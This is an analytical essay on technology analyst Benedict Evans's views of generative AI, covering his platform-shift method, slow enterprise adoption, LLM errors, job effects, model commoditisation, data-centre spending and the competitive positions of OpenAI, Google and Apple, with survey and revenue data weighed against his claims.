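# Benedict Evans on generative AI: adoption, economics and doubts about doom

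## Who Benedict Evans is and how he analyses technology

Benedict Evans is an independent technology analyst. He writes essays and a weekly newsletter and gives long slide presentations on where the technology industry is going. For the past few years his main subject has been generative AI, which produces text, images and code. He mostly discusses large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text. He thinks generative AI is about as important as the internet or the smartphone, and that companies will absorb it slowly. He also thinks nobody knows enough to predict that it will lead to human-level AI or a catastrophe.

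### Career and interests

Evans studied history at Cambridge, according to a promotional profile, Yespress' *The Man Who Tells Tech What It Means*. *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026), from Ben Thompson's newsletter Stratechery, outlines his career. He started in investment banking, covering telecoms companies, and then worked as an independent analyst of the mobile industry. In 2014 he joined Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, as a partner and analyst. He left in 2020 and has worked for himself again since. He now appears to be based in New York, according to Stratechery's February 2026 introduction and Leslie's *How To Think About AI and Jobs*, though Yespress and many other profiles place him in London.

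Large companies pay Evans to give presentations. In *Presentations*, he lists clients including Alphabet, Amazon, AT&T, Axa, L'Oréal, LVMH, Nasdaq, Verizon and Vodafone. Speaking and conferences make up about three quarters of his work and his newsletter the other quarter, according to a rough split given in a podcast interview (Network School, *#16*). He tells newsletter readers that he also consults on strategy (Evans, 2026). The newsletter's free edition carries advertising, some of it from firms that sell AI. For example, Attio, which makes AI software for managing customer contacts, sponsored a 2025 issue (Evans, 2025, *Benedict's Newsletter*). His former employer invests in AI companies and argues publicly over how governments should regulate them. He is still on good terms with the firm and was a guest on its podcast in December 2025 (Evans and Torenberg, 2025, *AI Eats the World*).

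None of this shows that anyone has bought an opinion, and the interests involved partly conflict. Evans argues that AI models are becoming commodities, products so alike that sellers compete mainly on price, which is bad news for the labs that venture firms have backed. His audience could influence him more subtly. Established companies such as Axa and Verizon pay him to speak, and they would presumably rather hear about a huge change that arrives slowly enough to plan for than about one that makes planning pointless. He describes roughly that slower kind of change, and he may well be right.

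### Where he publishes

The newsletter goes to nearly 200,000 people. Evans also records "Another Podcast" with the technology commentator Toni Cowan-Brown. But he sets out his view of the whole industry in the presentations, which anyone can download.

The titles of his decks roughly track what the industry was thinking about. He called three of them "Mobile is Eating the World" between 2013 and 2016. "Ten Year Futures" followed in 2017, then "The End of the Beginning" in 2018, "Shoulders of Giants" and "The Great Unbundling" at either end of 2020, "Three Steps to the Future" in 2021 and "The New Gatekeepers" in 2022. AI first appeared in a title in 2023, with "AI and Everything Else". From November 2024 every deck was called "AI eats the world", with new editions in May 2025, November 2025 and May 2026. Evans explained in Tech in Asia's *if ai eats world whats for dessert* (2026) that the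 phrase plays on a 2011 essay about software by Marc Andreessen, a16z's co-founder. He used to make one deck a year, but he told Stratechery that he now makes two because things are changing so fast.

The focus of "AI eats the world" changed over its four editions. In November 2024, Evans (2024) asked whether progress was slowing down and whether there was enough training data left. A year later, much of Evans (2025) dealt with money and electricity: what the big technology companies were spending on data centres, and what was stopping them from building faster. By May 2026 he had a thesis, which he labelled provisional. It included the claims that chat is a terrible way to use a computer and that general users will need apps built on top of the models.

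In November 2026 he replaced the title, which was itself a conclusion and which he had used for four editions, with "AI Questions". He presented the new deck at Slush, a startup conference in Helsinki, six months after a first attempt at a thesis. The new title fits his own description of his work, since he has always said that he offers questions.

### The method

Evans bases this analysis on the idea of the platform shift. He says that every 10 to 15 years the industry changes the technology it builds on, moving from mainframes to PCs, the web, smartphones and now generative AI. Investment and new companies move to the new platform. The old one carries on for decades, but nothing interesting happens there any more, and the company that dominated it often fails to dominate the next. Microsoft, for example, dominated PCs but got almost nowhere in phones. Wilson (2026) recounts in *AI Eats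 the World* that Evans opened his March 2026 talk with this pattern.

People can recognise that a platform shift is under way and still know very little about what it will look like. Evans likes to say that AI is in its "1997", and he made the comparison again in a May 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter. In 1997 the web was obviously important, but it was much less clear that search advertising would pay for a good deal of it.

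Evans expects a new technology to spread in three steps, "absorb, innovate, disrupt". First, companies absorb it by adding it as a feature to what they already do and automating the obvious tasks. Then somebody innovates by making products that would not have made sense before. Disruption comes last, when the technology changes the question an industry thought it was answering. Big Medium's *What Does AI Do to Software* quotes his stock example, photo sharing. People began by making a mobile app for Flickr, a website for storing photographs. Then they made Instagram, which was designed for phones from the start. Snap and TikTok came after that, and by then the old website was no guide to what new products would look like.

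The rest of his method is analogy. In the Stratechery interview, he starts with newspapers. Before the internet, nobody at a newspaper thought of it as a light manufacturing and trucking company, but owning presses and lorries was a large part of what kept competitors out. After the internet, journalism no longer depended on them. Evans asks whether LLMs might do the same to companies whose hidden asset is a building full of people doing something very boring. He then gives an example that points the other way. A retired accountant had told him about her first job, in the 1980s, when auditors checked payments among some 75 subsidiaries of one company by covering the floor of an empty meeting room with graph paper and filling it in for three months. Software does that now, and there are more auditors than there were then.

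He doesn't say which of the two stories AI will follow, which is typical of him. Discussing a new visual editor from Cursor, an AI coding assistant, Evans (2025) wrote of such products that "these aren't the answers, but they point to the questions". In the May 2026 deck, Evans (2026) similarly acknowledged that his answers might be wrong and hoped that his questions were right. Budd (2026), in *What Designers Should Take From Benedict Evans’ Latest AI Deck*, admires this approach and calls the deck a set of lenses more than an argument. Dubach, in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, is more critical and reduces the November 2025 deck to the claim that the change matters and the rest is unknown.

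Evans asks questions, but he also often asserts things, sometimes rudely, including forecasts that people can check. An analyst who only asked questions could never be wrong, but would tell readers nothing. Evans told Stratechery that it was "delusional" to think middle managers will build their own accounts-payable software with AI instead of buying it. He told Farnam Street that he expects AI to become so ordinary that in ten years "it'll just be software".

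### Centrist or sceptic

Evans calls himself a centrist on AI, joking that he thinks it is "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". His position is between people who think LLMs are a fad or a fraud and people who expect them to lead to machines that outdo humans at everything, perhaps within a few years. He is an enthusiast compared with the first group, and expects AI to be the centre of the technology industry for the next 10 to 15 years.

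Others focus mostly on the "only". 虎嗅网's *AI 经济学八条* (2026), a Chinese digest of his views on AI economics, introduces him as someone pouring cold water on the party. Contagious' *Benedict Evans*, an interview about his 2023 deck, took its headline from his remark that AI will just be software unless it kills us all. Both labels are fair, because they concern different questions. Evans has no doubt that AI matters, but he is sceptical that it belongs in a different class from the web and the smartphone. In 2026, people who follow AI closely disagree most about that second question.

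### His record before ChatGPT

Evans was writing about machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Readers can therefore test his method on that earlier writing.

In "Voice and the uncanny valley of AI" (2017), for example, Evans argued that machine learning had solved only half the problem of voice assistants. A device such as Amazon's Alexa could now turn speech into text and text into a structured request, but a person still had to build each answer in advance. Since a company could build only a few hundred answers and users could ask anything, a voice assistant would work where people already knew what they could ask, and disappoint them elsewhere, until somebody built general AI.

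This was a very good description of the next five years, when most people used their smart speakers for music and timers. Then LLMs arrived and could answer open-ended questions without anyone writing the answers first, though by Evans's own standards they are not general AI. He had not considered this solution. Products have been slower to use it than one might guess. Thompson (2026), in *The iPhone’s Last Stand*, judges that Apple's Siri appears to work at last, though it isn't state of the art. The journalist John Battelle was still complaining about the limits of his Google Home the same month. One argument in the 2017 essay has aged well. Evans said that voice might be the wrong interface for many jobs even if the machine understood every word, because it doesn't show you what you can do, as a screen does. He makes the same argument about chat in his May 2026 deck.

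"Ways to think about machine learning" (2018) is the most influential of the early essays, but it has held up less well. Its best-known image is "infinite interns". Evans wrote that a ten-year-old can sort photographs into men and women, and an intern can pick out the interesting one. He thought machine learning had reached the level of the ten-year-old and might reach that of a teenager, but he doubted it would ever reach that of the intern. Still, a company with a million tireless teenagers could listen to every customer call and inspect every card payment, which no company could afford to do with people. He compared machine learning to the relational database, which was invented in the 1970s and ended up in nearly all business software without one company owning everything.

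The economic half of this holds up. Machine learning did spread into everything, and the image still explains well why cheap, mediocre judgement is valuable. The technical half does not hold up, because Evans expected a great many narrow systems. He thought data was specific to its task, so records of gas turbines would improve a system for gas turbines but not one that read handwriting. Instead, a single kind of model, trained on nearly everything, now reads handwriting, drafts contracts and writes code. Evans also told Stratechery in February 2026 that AI had made any given piece of software ten times quicker and cheaper to produce, and perhaps a hundred times, which is more than any intern could do.

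His predictions about cars were better. In "Cars and second order consequences" (2017), he estimated that full autonomy was perhaps five to ten years away, when some carmakers were promising it sooner. Most of the essay was about what would follow, such as the effects on petrol stations and city parking. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere, and the effects on parking have hardly begun. In another essay that year, he asked whether the company with the most driving data would have a network effect, so that each new user improved its product and rivals could never catch up. He now asks the same question about the AI labs.

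The accuracy of the remaining pieces is harder to judge. In 2016 Evans expected the camera to become a general input for computers, which it has. "Ten Year Futures" also suggested that mixed-reality glasses might succeed the smartphone, and in 2026 he and Thompson were still discussing whether anything can displace the phone. "Notes on AI Bias" (2019) warned that a system may learn the wrong pattern, as when a skin-cancer detector learns to spot the rulers that doctors put in photographs of tumours. It argued that the real danger is a person who trusts the output. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Evans's other 2019 essay, on face recognition, separated the harm such systems do when they fail from the harm they do when they work, and compared the alarm about them to earlier fears about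 databases.

### The trouble with analogy

Evans has a good record on how technology spreads and what hinders it, but he underestimated how capable the technology would become in the case that matters most. That mistake is directly relevant to the main objection to his method.

The objection is that the analogy assumes what is in dispute, which is whether generative AI belongs on a list with mainframes, PCs, the web and smartphones. Those were all tools that people used to do work. If AI comes to do the work itself, including the work of improving AI, it may not belong on that list. One could as easily compare AI with electricity, a comparison that Evans and his a16z host discussed in December 2025, or with the arrival of human beings, and history doesn't establish which comparison is right.

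Evans doesn't claim that AI will repeat any particular past technology shift. 虎嗅网 summarises him as saying that AI might resemble Windows, which became a lasting monopoly, or Netscape, the browser that started the web boom and then died, and that betting on either outcome is dangerous. Past shifts also differed from one another, and people in each thought theirs had no precedent. But he concedes that AI is unlike earlier shifts in that nobody has a theory of LLMs that would tell us how good they will get. In 2007, everybody knew roughly what a phone could not do, because batteries and radio networks have known limits.

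This answer works for the questions he is usually paid to discuss, such as whether the first company into a market keeps it. A strategist needs several possible outcomes for such questions, and the past supplies them. The answer works much less well for the size of the change. If nobody knows the limits of the technology, nobody knows that it is *only* the biggest thing since the iPhone. The "only" rests on a list, and conceding that the limits are unknown puts that list in doubt.

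## His case that AI is widely tried but slowly absorbed

Evans thinks that people and companies will be slow to find uses for generative AI even if it works very well, and that for many jobs it doesn't yet work well enough. His argument starts from the fact that a great many people have tried a chatbot but far fewer use one every day.

### Weekly users and daily users

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. It was a website, so nobody had to buy a device first. By mid-2024, when Evans wrote *The AI summer*, a quarter to a third of people in the developed world had tried it, but most of them had played with it once or twice or went back only every couple of weeks. A year later, in *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, he put daily use at between 5% and 15% of people, with at least twice as many using a chatbot weekly. He thinks the daily number is the important one, since somebody who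 opened WhatsApp once a month wasn't really using it. He couldn't tell whether people needed more time to form the habit or a chatbot was the wrong product for most of them.

His own readers are unusual. He polled them in September 2025, and 79% used AI every day, according to the asset manager Robeco.

In his May 2026 deck, Evans reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, about 5% of them paying. Based on totals that people shared from OpenAI's end-of-year "Wrapped" promotion, he also reported that at least 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. He concluded that consumer use was "a mile wide and an inch deep".

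The 1,000-message figure, which works out to 2.7 a day over a year, shows that use is light but not that it is less than daily. Somebody who sent ChatGPT two messages every day would have sent 730 and counted as a light user, while somebody who sent 25 every Sunday would have sent 1,300. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), Evans correctly calculated fewer than three prompts a day, but then wrote as if these people used ChatGPT "a couple of times a week at most", which doesn't follow. Anyone who joined in the autumn also had only a few months to reach 1,000. Use per person has been rising too. Epoch AI, a research group, found that messages grew faster than weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025.

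Surveys that ask people how often they use AI are better evidence, and they partly support him. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of Americans surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI, but only a quarter of those users, or about 15% of everyone surveyed, did so every day. That is the top of the range Evans gave a year earlier. But nearly 90% of users now use it every week. People who tried a chatbot and gave up may not call themselves users, so this figure may slightly overstate how many people keep using AI. Even so, his 2024 account of people trying it and then giving up is out of date.

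### The empty text box

In *Looking for AI use-cases*, Evans explains the gap with the story of VisiCalc, the first successful computer spreadsheet. Dan Bricklin had the idea when he saw a professor drawing up a spreadsheet in chalk and realised that software could do it. VisiCalc let accountants do a week's work in an afternoon, and those who saw it wanted to buy it, even though the Apple II they needed to run it cost about $12,000 in 2024 money. A lawyer who saw it might have been just as impressed but had no use for it. Lawyers needed a word processor, which somebody else had to invent. Evans said that after more than a year of experimenting with chatbots, he was in the lawyer's position.

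In *Unbundling AI*, Evans (2023) argues that a chatbot leaves users to work out what to do with it. He compares it to a blank Excel grid, which could also hold anything, but Excel offers templates and lets users see and edit what they are making. With a chatbot, they type something, press go and try again if the result is wrong, which he likens to playing Battleship. He doesn't think learning prompting tricks solves this, because it amounts to learning a command line, which graphical interfaces made unnecessary for most people.

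He therefore expects startups to split the general model into many products that each do one job. This has already happened to Excel, where nearly every template became a company. In *Building AI products*, Evans points out that people buy drills, washing machines and blenders, not boxes of electric motors. Some AI products will limit the model to one field and add buttons, and others will hide it so that users don't know it is there.

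This argument convincingly explains why most office workers don't know what to type, but it is less convincing as a limit on the models. A good model can ask what you are trying to do and then build a suitable tool on the spot, a possibility Evans raises and leaves open. Claude Code, one of the most successful AI products for programmers, started as a command line, which is some evidence against his argument. But programmers like command lines, so they may not be good evidence about lawyers.

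### Errors

The second obstacle is that LLMs are probabilistic. Ordinary software is deterministic and gives the same correct output each time, whereas an LLM produces what a good answer would probably look like. Evans thinks this is fine for a draft email or fifty ideas for an advertisement, where a person can spot the mistakes, but not for questions such as visa rules. When he asked ChatGPT about those, it got most of them partly or wholly wrong. In *Are better models better?* (January 2025), he described asking it how many elevator operators worked in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT gave a wrong number unaided, and still failed after he gave it the census document and told it where to look.

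His most careful example is *The Deep Research problem*, published the following month. Deep Research is an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes a report. OpenAI's product page included a sample report on smartphones, a market Evans knows well, so he checked one line, the split between iPhones and Android phones in Japan.

| Source of the figure | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample report | 69% | 31% |
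| Kantar, the research firm behind the source it cited | 36% | 63% |
| A Japanese regulator's survey | 47% | 53% |

The report cited Statcounter and Statista. Statcounter measures web traffic, which overstates iPhone adoption because iPhone owners use their phones more, and it hadn't shown 69% for over a year. Statista republishes other people's data, and its figure came from Kantar, whose numbers were nearly the reverse of the report's. The model chose poor sources, as an inexperienced intern might, and then failed to copy the number correctly from either. Evans says LLMs are good at working out what a vague question about "adoption" probably means but bad at fetching an exact figure, which databases have done well for decades.

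Evans argues that better models won't help much unless they are always right. If one model gets 85% of a table right and the next gets 91%, he still has to check every number, and might as well have done the work himself.

This is too strong. If a table has 20 numbers and each is independently right 98% of the time, about one table in three will contain a mistake, and Evans is correct that nobody should trust it unchecked. At 99.9%, only about one table in fifty will contain a mistake, and people accept worse than that from human analysts. Evans himself had written a month earlier that models might end up right 99.99% of the time, and that it might not matter then whether they understood anything.

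Models also differ in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often they guess on questions they can't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates cover only the questions a model can't answer correctly, so a model with a high rate may still answer many questions correctly. But anyone deciding which answers to check would much prefer the 4% model. Evans says errors are, as far as anyone knows, a fundamental property of the technology. The size of this range suggests that developers have a good deal of control over at least one kind of error.

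Errors do least harm in programming, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. In early 2025 Evans named software development and marketing as the two fields where generative AI clearly had product-market fit, meaning that people needed it enough to use it regularly and pay. By May 2026 coding stood out on its own. He showed a chart of company spending on AI by use, with coding first, captioned "ChatGPT, make me a chart of product-market fit". In the same presentation he suggested that AI can automate anything where people can check results at scale. If so, other fields may follow coding, since machines can also check at least some of the results in engineering, finance and science.

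### Cheap code and slow companies

AI has made code so easy to produce that some people in Silicon Valley expect everyone to make their own software or have the model do the task directly. Evans (2026) argues in *AI, tools and transformation* that they misunderstand where software comes from. Most people don't build tools or think about how someone could redesign their job. A great divorce lawyer spends the day thinking about clients, not about what great legal software would do. Even for people who do build tools, most of the tasks worth automating weren't obvious beforehand, and several companies failed at each before one found the right approach.

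Then everybody else has to use the new tool. Changing how a company pays its suppliers might affect 50 or 500 people in five departments, with three big record-keeping systems and four sets of regulations. One employee with a clever idea can't make that change, because it takes a decision, a purchase and, in Evans's phrase, "an 18-month sales process".

He also explains why companies end up with hundreds of applications. A firm that hires five graduates a year can manage with email and a shared spreadsheet. PwC, the accounting firm, hires 3,000 or 4,000 and needs everyone to follow the same procedure, with security, audits and somebody accountable when it fails. AI makes the spreadsheet approach much easier, but large firms still have the same reasons to move to dedicated software.

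This is probably the best part of his case, because it would hold even if the models stopped making mistakes. Its weakness is that it describes existing companies, while a new competitor that starts with AI doesn't have 500 people to persuade. Eighteen months also seems less long now that ChatGPT has been out for four years.

### What workplace surveys show

The strongest evidence against slow adoption comes from nationally representative surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64, which the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming run and publish on Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Evans doesn't dispute the speed, but he thinks the comparison is unfair because PCs were expensive and ChatGPT runs on machines people already own.

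The same surveys support his view that AI use is still shallow. In August 2026, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but time spent using it made up only 5.3% of all working hours, and it saved 2.1% of them. In a 40-hour week, that is about two hours of use and 50 minutes saved, averaged over all workers, including those who never use it. The share of workers using it had been 40.7% in November 2025 and 45.2% in May, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). The August figure is one low reading from a holiday month, so it doesn't provide good evidence of a plateau or any evidence of a boom.

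The polling company Gallup found steadier growth. Of the 23,717 employees it surveyed in February 2026, 13% used AI daily, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. By August, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* put daily use at 16%, with 32% using AI at least a few times a week. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and no higher than 17% in any other industry. Over the same six months, the share of employees who said their organisation had integrated AI rose from 41% to 49%, which is a quick rise if companies need years to absorb the technology.

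Integrating AI doesn't mean reorganising around it, however. Among employees of organisations that had adopted AI, 65% told Gallup in May that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they make. Evans would call this the absorb stage. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals were using it for work, although the figure for firms gives small and large ones equal weight.

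Averages hide large differences between workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer, found that 9% of workers say AI saves them eight hours a week or more, and that this group accounts for over half of all the hours saved. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow", and found that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use it. People doing nearly the same job therefore make different choices. This fits Evans's point that someone has to notice a use for AI, but it fits his VisiCalc story less well, because in that story the accountants all saw the use at once.

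### Agents and devices

An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser. In January 2025 Evans wrote that agents "might be the Next Big Thing or might be forgotten in six months". They were not forgotten, and by November 2026 the best public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, according to METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

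In February 2026 he raised a more specific doubt, describing a "widget fallacy", the recurring belief that one simple standard interface can stand in for many complicated products. An agent asked to take a recipe from Instagram and order the ingredients from Instacart, a grocery delivery company, will sooner or later run into an exception that needs a human decision and the real product's screens. Instacart also earns its profits from advertising, so it has little reason to welcome customers who never see an ad. Better models can handle the exceptions but can't give Instacart a reason to cooperate, though an agent that uses the ordinary website as a person does may not need its help.

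Evans is just as unsure about new devices. In the May 2026 deck, he lists wearables with voice and AI browsers as ideas that may or may not last, next to a long list of forgotten internet and mobile products. Reviewers panned the first two well-known AI gadgets, the Humane AI Pin (a small computer worn on clothing) and the Rabbit R1 (a handheld assistant), as GZERO Media recounted. The pin disappeared in early 2025 after HP bought Humane. The R1 was still going in March 2026 thanks to stubbornness, software updates and luck, according to an assessment relayed by Reece (2026). Two bad products from small companies don't rule out a good one, but they show that putting a chatbot in a new device doesn't give people a reason to carry it.

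### Jobs

In *AI and the automation of work* (2023), Evans starts his discussion of jobs with the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so people lose whatever a machine takes. But if machines make shoes cheaper, people buy more shoes and have money left over for other things, which somebody has to make. He adds the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because people would find more uses for the engines. Typewriters and carbon paper let one clerk do the work of ten, and offices then hired far more clerks. In May 2026, Andreessen Horowitz, Evans's former employer, used the lump-of-labour argument against fears about AI (Fortune, 2026).

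Some jobs do disappear. Otis launched an automatic elevator in 1950, and a button replaced the elevator attendant, whose job was a single task. Adding up numbers was only one of an accountant's many tasks, and the number of accountants grew by 60% in the decade after the spreadsheet, according to Semafor's *Workers need to figure out their ‘real’ job in AI age* (2026), which covered a talk Evans gave in March. Evans tells workers to figure out what their customers are really paying for.

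That is sensible advice, but it is much easier to sort jobs this way in hindsight. Outsourced office work in the Philippines employs about 2 million people and makes up 8% of the country's economy. In his deck, Evans asks whether that work is a job or a task but doesn't answer.

A more basic reply is that the lump-of-labour argument shows there will be more work, but not that people will do it. In the past, people got the new jobs because no machine could do them. If AI can do those too, and more cheaply, employers will use AI. The economist Susskind (2025) describes one force that substitutes for workers and another that raises demand for them. According to Susskind, the second has tended to be stronger so far, but that record comes from past machines.

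Evans states this objection fairly. He agrees that if a machine could do anything people can do, "you don't need the person". But he finds the argument close to circular and says we have no such machine. The objection would still hold without one if AI could learn new tasks faster than the people it displaces can retrain.

So far the American data look more like his account. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimated that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than it would have on its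 earlier trend. Evans told Wealthsimple that although adoption has been fast, the layoffs will not happen quickly.

Workers are more worried than these numbers would suggest. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% think technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Hiring had stalled by November, and workers may have noticed. Layoff counts don't include the jobs companies leave unfilled when people leave.

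## His case that AI models are becoming commodities

Evans doubts that the AI labs will keep much of the money companies spend on AI. In his May 2026 deck, he presented his argument as a "provisional thesis". Most people will need applications rather than a bare chatbot, and a few labs can't build all of those. The labs' models are about equally good, and none has a network effect. The models therefore become infrastructure, and the profits go to whoever makes the products.

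In his February 2026 essay on OpenAI, Evans points out that AI labs lack the advantage Microsoft had with Windows. Developers wrote for Windows because it had nearly all the users, and people bought it because it had nearly all the software. But people who use an app built on an AI model don't know or care which model it is, just as people who use Snap don't care whose cloud it runs on.

He is right about network effects, but in the deck he calls the models very similar only "for most general and consumer use", and most general users don't pay. The money comes largely from companies, above all for coding, and a programmer who gives a model a day's work cares a lot whether the model finishes it. So his evidence is strongest for the part of the market with the least revenue. The labs also don't need to build every application if they build the few that make most of the money, as Anthropic did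 with Claude Code.

### The comparison with mobile networks

About 15 years ago, smartphones overloaded the phone networks, much as AI agents are now overloading data centres. Mobile data traffic has since risen more than 1,500-fold, according to the misdated newsletter *31 June 2026* (Evans, 2026). Operators responded by spending about $200 billion a year on their networks and selling capped bundles at a flat rate. Evans expects AI companies to do the same, because customers can't judge the value of a megabyte or of a token, the small piece of text by which labs charge. Mobile networks now take in about a trillion dollars a year, but their shares have been flat for decades, while other companies made the things people wanted the data for.

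In *Ways to think about token pricing* (July 2026), Evans rejects the more common comparison of AI to the fibre-optic cables of the dotcom boom. Telecoms companies laid fibre far ahead of demand, whereas AI companies can't build data centres fast enough to meet it. Most of the cost of fibre was also in digging the trench once, while a lab must keep buying or renting chips to answer more requests.

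Mobile networks are a better comparison, but they improved much more slowly. Growth of 1,500-fold over 15 years is about 63% a year, while Evans says the efficiency of running AI models improves 50- to 100-fold a year. The best models also keep gaining new abilities, so an older model may not be able to do a job at all, whereas an older phone network can still carry a video slowly. METR reported models handling 27-hour software tasks in November 2026, up from about an hour in March 2025, so a lab that stayed a year ahead could charge a great deal.

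Phone companies also tried and failed to build the leading applications, whereas AI labs made both ChatGPT and Claude Code. And labs can refuse to supply a competitor. A digest by Rangle (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew its models from the coding tool Cursor when SpaceX bought it. How much that hurts Cursor depends on whether its users are happy with another lab's models, which is the point in dispute.

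Evans says analogies can't predict anything, but he offers others. One is chipmaking, where the cost of a leading factory doubles every four years. Dozens of companies once competed at the cutting edge, and now only TSMC is left. He notes that even TSMC made $53 billion last year, less than half of what Apple made.

TSMC is a strange example of a commodity supplier, because it earns high margins on the chips it makes for Apple, even though it has no say over what Apple does with them. Evans claims both that labs won't control what others build and that they will have to sell at close to cost, but the TSMC example supports only the first claim. He does allow that labs might end up with high margins, but then they wouldn't be selling a commodity in the ordinary sense.

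### Spending and bubbles

In May, Evans put the planned 2026 capex of Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon's cloud business at $700 billion, against about $300 billion for the whole telecoms industry. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the forecasts as of late October at $720–740 billion, now counting all of Amazon. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

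Evans explains the spending by quoting Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who considers under-investing a much greater risk than over-investing. A company that misses a platform shift can end up like Microsoft in phones, whereas the "very worst case" of building too much, according to Mark Zuckerberg, is having built a couple of years early.

But Google expects its servers to last about six years, so leaving them idle for two would waste a third of their life. Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta could resell any spare capacity, but Evans replies that if AI turns out to need less computing than expected, everyone else will be selling theirs too. The companies also have less room for mistakes than before. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's count.

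Nobody can say how much capacity AI labs will need, because use and efficiency are both changing so fast. Suppose a lab spends $100 million a month answering requests. If use grows tenfold while the cost of each request falls fiftyfold, its monthly bill falls to $20 million. If users then move to a model that costs five times as much per request, the bill returns to $100 million. Evans (2026) says in *19 April 2026* that programmers with agents were suddenly using thousands of times more tokens. If use grew a thousandfold in this example, the monthly bill would be $2 billion even with the fiftyfold fall in the cost of each request.

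Evans sees signs of a bubble. In April, Allbirds, which had just agreed to sell its shoe business for very little, announced a vague plan to go into AI data centres, and its shares rose fivefold. He called this typical of bubbles, but added that investors have few ways to buy shares in AI directly. In February he described "scare trades", in which investors sold shares in one industry after another, fearing AI would ruin it, while also worrying that AI spending wouldn't pay off (Evans, 2026, *15 February 2026*). OpenAI had scaled back its plans by then, according to Evans (2026, *22 February 2026*). After announcing $1.4 trillion of commitments with no timeline, it was telling investors it would spend $600 billion by 2030.

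He still doesn't predict a crash. Demand is ahead of supply, and he thinks people usually underestimate the market for something new. In 2014 a finance professor valued Uber by estimating the size of the taxi market and assuming Uber would get a tenth of it, or about $18 billion of rides in 2024. Uber's customers spent $83 billion on rides that year, and about as much again on its other services. This is a good reason not to dismiss AI spending just because today's software market is too small to repay it. But Uber succeeded, and many companies that hoped to create a new market did not.

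### OpenAI, Google and Apple

Evans's February essay argues that others can match all of OpenAI's technology, since about half a dozen organisations make competitive frontier models and overtake one another every few weeks. OpenAI has the most users, but most of them use ChatGPT lightly. Evans compares the company to Netscape. A browser and a chatbot are both a box for input and a box for output, so it is hard to build a noticeably better one. Microsoft beat Netscape because it could put its own browser in front of every Windows user, and Google and Meta can do much the same with their chatbots.

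OpenAI's advertising is partly meant to cover the cost of serving the more than 90% of users who don't pay. It would also let OpenAI give them its best and most expensive models, in the hope that they use ChatGPT more. Evans doubts this will work on people who can't think of anything to ask. He also thinks that OpenAI's enormous spending on data centres may do no more than let it compete.

The essay describes the consumer market well, but revenue grew fastest elsewhere. Evans wrote that Anthropic had "close to zero consumer awareness", yet its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, mostly because companies were buying coding agents. OpenAI's was apparently a little over $30 billion, though the two figures aren't quite comparable because Anthropic counts revenue before paying its cloud partners their share.

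Evans thinks Google is in a stronger position because it has competitive models, products that billions of people already use, and profits from advertising. He cites a September 2025 survey by the consultancy Bain as a sign that Americans were so far using AI search more alongside ordinary search than instead of it, but warns that this is very early. Google also makes things harder for OpenAI and Anthropic because it can afford to sell its models at cost while using them to improve a more profitable business, which the other two don't have. But Google's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, so it can't subsidise everything indefinitely.

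Apple has gone furthest in treating models as components. In "Apple intelligence and AI maximalism" (2024), Evans read Apple's first AI plans as a bet that models would be commodity infrastructure inside its products. Small models would run on the phone, where Apple pays nothing per request, and ChatGPT would be an optional extra. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would power the new Siri. This supports Evans's case, since Apple could choose its supplier. But Apple had spent years trying to make a good model itself, so the deal also suggests that buying one is much easier.

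### Will the labs keep their pricing power?

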